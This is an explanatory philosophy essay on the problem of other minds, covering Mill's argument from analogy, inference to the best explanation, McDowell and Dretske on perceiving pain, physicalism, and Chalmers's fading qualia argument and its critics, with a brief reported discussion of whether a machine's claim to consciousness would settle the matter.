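The traditional answer is an argument from analogy, which John Stuart Mill put forward in 1865. Mill observed that other people have bodies like his, and that in his own case such a body was a condition of having feelings. Other people also behave in the ways his feelings caused him to behave. He concluded that they have feelings too. He was replying to Thomas Reid, who had argued that Descartes's starting point leads to *solipsism*, the view that one's own mind is the only one.

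The usual objection is that Mill generalises from one instance. Anna would be generalising from herself to about eight billion other people. *All My Friends are Zombies* (2024) compares Mill to someone who opens an oyster, finds a pearl, and concludes that other oysters have pearls.

Ayer replied that a person has many instances to generalize from, because she has often noticed that her own pains accompany her own cries. But these instances all come from one person, so they fit equally well with the hypothesis that she is the only one who feels anything.

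The philosopher Alec Hyslop, in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, defends a better reply, that one case can be enough if it reveals a causal connection. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of a metal doesn't need to melt the rest to know theirs. Hyslop thinks the argument should start from the brain rather than behaviour, because similar causes have similar effects, but similar behaviour can have different causes. If activity in Anna's brain causes her pain, similar activity in Ben's should cause pain in him.

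Even epiphenomenalists can use this version, because it doesn't require Ben's pain to make him limp. But Ben's brain is not exactly like Anna's, and she can't learn from her own case alone which similarities matter. The chemist already knows that samples of a pure metal behave alike, but an oyster may have a pearl because of something that happened only to that oyster.

### Feelings as the best explanation

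Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody can see, because electrons explain what their instruments record. Anna might similarly believe in Ben's pain because it explains his behaviour. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that this kind of explanation is much more plausible than the alternatives, such as God working other people like puppets, or Pargetter being the only person with mental states that caused his behaviour. He thought this kind of argument could also support belief in the mental states of animals whose behaviour is unlike ours.

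McGinn observes in *Our Knowledge of Other Minds* that the argument fits naturally with the view that mental states cause behaviour. Epiphenomenalists reject that view, so they cannot say that Ben limps because it hurts. On their view, his brain explains the limp, and adding a feeling with no effects would not improve the explanation.

Andrew Melnyk argues that even if feelings cause behaviour, behaviour alone is not enough evidence for them. Ben's limp is a reason to believe that damage has caused some inner state that makes him favour one foot, but his zombie twin would have a state like that too. To conclude that the state *hurts*, Anna has to add what she knows from her own case, which brings back the argument from analogy.

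Chalmers doubts that anyone will find a better answer than inference to the best explanation, although he concedes that experience is not needed to explain behaviour. A dualist can save the inference by using it to explain the link between brain activity and experience instead. Anna knows that her own brain activity comes with experience, and the simplest law that explains this would presumably apply to Ben's brain too. A law that applied only to Anna would make her an exception for no apparent reason.

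### Seeing that someone is in pain

Some philosophers deny that Anna has to infer anything. John McDowell holds that one can "literally perceive" in a person's face or behaviour that they are in pain. On his account, a wince either expresses pain or only appears to, much like Macpherson's good and bad cases. When Ben's wince expresses pain, Anna can know he is in pain by seeing it, even though he could have fooled her by pretending.

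Dretske makes a more modest claim. You can see *that* a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat, and Ben's wife can see that he is angry if he would not look the way he does to her unless he were angry. But Dretske thinks we presuppose that Ben has a mind rather than learn it by looking, so his account does not remove the doubt about zombies.

Hyslop objects that even if genuine anger is visible, nobody can see *that* it is genuine. McDowell could answer, as Anna did about herself, that a person in the good case can have evidence that someone in the bad case lacks. This is harder to believe about Ben. Anna could say that her own experience was part of her judgement, but Ben's pain is not part of anything she thinks, and the light reaching her from his face would be the same if he felt nothing. If his pain has no effect on his face, it is also hard to understand how his face could show it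 to her.

### What physicalism guarantees

Physicalists say that any physical duplicate of a conscious being is conscious. If pain is a certain pattern of firing neurons, a scientist who found that pattern in Ben would have found his pain.

But Ben is not a duplicate of Anna. Physicalism implies that some physical feature of Anna makes her conscious, but not which one, and Ben could in principle lack that feature. Hyslop argues that no theory of mind makes the problem of other minds any easier. A theory of mind has to fit everyone's mind, but theorists can check it directly against only their own. So anyone who uses functionalism to prove that others have minds is relying on a theory they could not know to be true of others without already knowing that others have minds.

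This is a fair objection to anyone who just assumes a theory, but a physicalist can give some support for theirs. Suppose Anna's pain makes her limp, and a certain process in her brain is a sufficient cause of the limp. The simplest conclusion is that the pain is that process. A similar process makes Ben limp, so he is presumably in pain too. If Carroll's poetic naturalism is right, it leaves even less room for doubt, because talk of Ben's pain is then just a useful way of describing what his body is doing. A dualist will reply that both arguments identify a cause of limping without showing that Ben feels pain.

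### How a dualist can believe in other minds

Dualists who think zombies are possible needn't worry that Ben is one. Chalmers gives the example of a plate that flies upward when released in a vacuum on a planet's surface. This involves no contradiction, but the laws of nature rule it out. In his view, the laws that connect brains with experience rule out zombies in the same way.

However, nobody has ever watched brain activity produce experience in someone else, whereas people have watched many plates fall. As Chalmers says, "we do not see conscious experience in anyone". He therefore needs another reason to believe in a law that covers Ben as well as himself.

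In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that experience depends on functional organisation, meaning a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on signals from outside. Under his *principle of organisational invariance*, any two systems have the same kind of experience if they have the same organisation in enough detail to determine how they are disposed to behave.

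### Replacing neurons one at a time

His first argument for the principle is the *fading qualia* argument. He imagines himself at a basketball game, with fans shouting, bright red and yellow uniforms on the court, and a throbbing headache. The argument then goes:

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, could have the same functional organisation as Chalmers but no experience.
2. Replace one of Chalmers's neurons with a chip that responds to the same signals in the same way. Then replace a second neuron, and continue until only chips are left.
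3. His organisation and behaviour stay the same throughout, but he begins with rich experience and, like Robot, ends with none.
4. So his experience either disappears suddenly at some step or fades gradually.
5. If it disappears suddenly, swapping a single neuron can switch off everything he sees, hears and feels. No known law of nature has a jump like that.
6. If it fades, then somewhere in the middle there is a person, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who is conscious but wrong about almost everything he experiences.
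7. Both outcomes are very implausible, so Robot is probably conscious after all.

Joe praises the bright red uniforms, but he experiences a tepid pink. He complains about the noise and his headache, but he hears only a distant rumble and feels only the mildest twinge. He is perfectly rational, which in Chalmers's view distinguishes him from patients who deny that they are blind. Chalmers finds it believable that a zombie could be wrong about all this, since a zombie has no conscious subject to be mistaken, but much less believable that a rational, conscious person could be.

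John Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might notice, want to shout that he was going blind, and be horrified to hear his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in Joe's brain could correspond to this horror, because it is still organised like the brain of someone enjoying a basketball game. Joe therefore believes what he says, unless beliefs can be entirely independent of the brain.

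The most serious objection is that Joe's mistake may not be so implausible. His chips send the rest of his brain the same signals his neurons used to send, so whatever he uses to examine his experience would miss the change. The argument already assumes that Robot's reports are no evidence of what it experiences, and Joe says the same things because he has the same organisation. Chalmers answers that Joe is rational and nothing in him is malfunctioning. Ned Block objected in 2023 that Joe's introspection clearly is malfunctioning, since it gives the wrong answer every time. Anyone who insists that it is healthy because its organisation is normal is assuming that organisation is all that matters.

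In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) suspects that defenders can repair this weakness, and suggests another way to resist the argument. Suppose someone gradually replaces the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it will be indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there will never be a bronze of anyone else. If an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, replacing neurons may have a similar result. It becomes indeterminate whether Joe has a brain, and therefore whether he has the vivid experience of the game, but he never has a faded experience instead. In that case, nobody is both definitely conscious and badly mistaken.

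Mogensen's proposal runs into difficulty if a surgeon replaces all the neurons for vision first. One would then expect Joe to go on hearing the crowd while seeing nothing, and not to notice. To avoid this, Mogensen has to say that the activity involved in hearing produces experience only as part of the pattern in the whole brain. Chalmers also doubts that it can ever be indeterminate whether someone is conscious.

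The fading qualia argument makes it more plausible that consciousness depends on organisation rather than material, but it can't be Anna's first reason for believing that Ben is conscious. It relies on the premise that rational, conscious people are usually right about their experience. Anna can check this directly only in her own case, and other people's reports are evidence for it only if those people are conscious. Ben's organisation also differs from Anna's, since no two people's brains are wired alike, and Chalmers admits that his principle doesn't specify which kinds of organisation produce experience. He also says that nobody can disprove that only one being is conscious, and he offers the argument only as a reason to find some hypotheses more plausible than others.

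In 2018, Chalmers and Carroll discussed whether a machine could settle whether it was conscious by saying so. Chalmers thought such a claim would be very interesting but would "probably not" settle whether the machine had experience. Carroll brought up Alan Turing, who had proposed judging machines by their conversation. As Carroll remembered it, Turing considered the difference between being conscious and only imitating consciousness meaningless, because nobody could test for it. Chalmers replied that the difference matters a great deal, because whether machines have experience affects how we ought to treat them. Under his own principle, a machine's organisation is better evidence of consciousness than its words. He would expect a machine to be conscious if it had the same organisation as a human brain in enough detail.

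### Certainty about oneself and doubt about others

What Anna can know about Ben depends on what experience is, and so does what she can know about herself.

| View of experience | What Anna can know about herself | What she can know about Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Non-physical, with no effects | That she is conscious, with certainty, if acquaintance can justify the belief | That he is probably conscious, if the laws that apply to her brain also apply to his |
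| Non-physical, but moves matter | That she is conscious, partly because her experience causes her belief | That he is probably conscious, if he could not behave as he does without experience |
| A physical state, though zombies are conceivable | The same | That he is conscious, if his brain has the relevant kind of state |
| A way of describing what people do (Carroll) | That she is conscious in the sense in which anyone who functions as she does is conscious | The same, from how he behaves and how his brain works |
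| An illusion | That she is conscious only in the functional sense | The same |

On the first view, Anna has the greatest certainty about her own pain and the weakest grounds for believing in Ben's, for the same reason. Her evidence for her own pain is the pain itself, and no description of her brain or behaviour could replace it. But she can only ever have descriptions of Ben's brain and behaviour. If she accepted such descriptions as enough evidence, she could be nearly as sure of his pain as of her own, but the description that fits her would also fit her zombie twin, who feels no pain.

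Ludwig Wittgenstein thought the gap might be even wider, because if Anna learns what pain is only by feeling it, it is unclear what she means when she supposes that Ben feels pain. She might answer that she means he has what she has when her toe hurts. Wittgenstein compared this to explaining "it is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock. *All My Friends are Zombies* raises the possibility that the mistake is to picture the mind as a private inner world. But some of that privacy is hard to give up, because it is also why a zombie's claim to be in pain doesn't count against Anna's knowledge of her own pain.

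Anna can keep her certainty without concluding that she is alone. Hyslop notes that we can know something without knowing it directly. Anna has never seen the inside of Ben's fridge, but she can know that there is milk in it if he has just come home with some. She could also open the fridge and look, though, which she can't do with Ben's mind.
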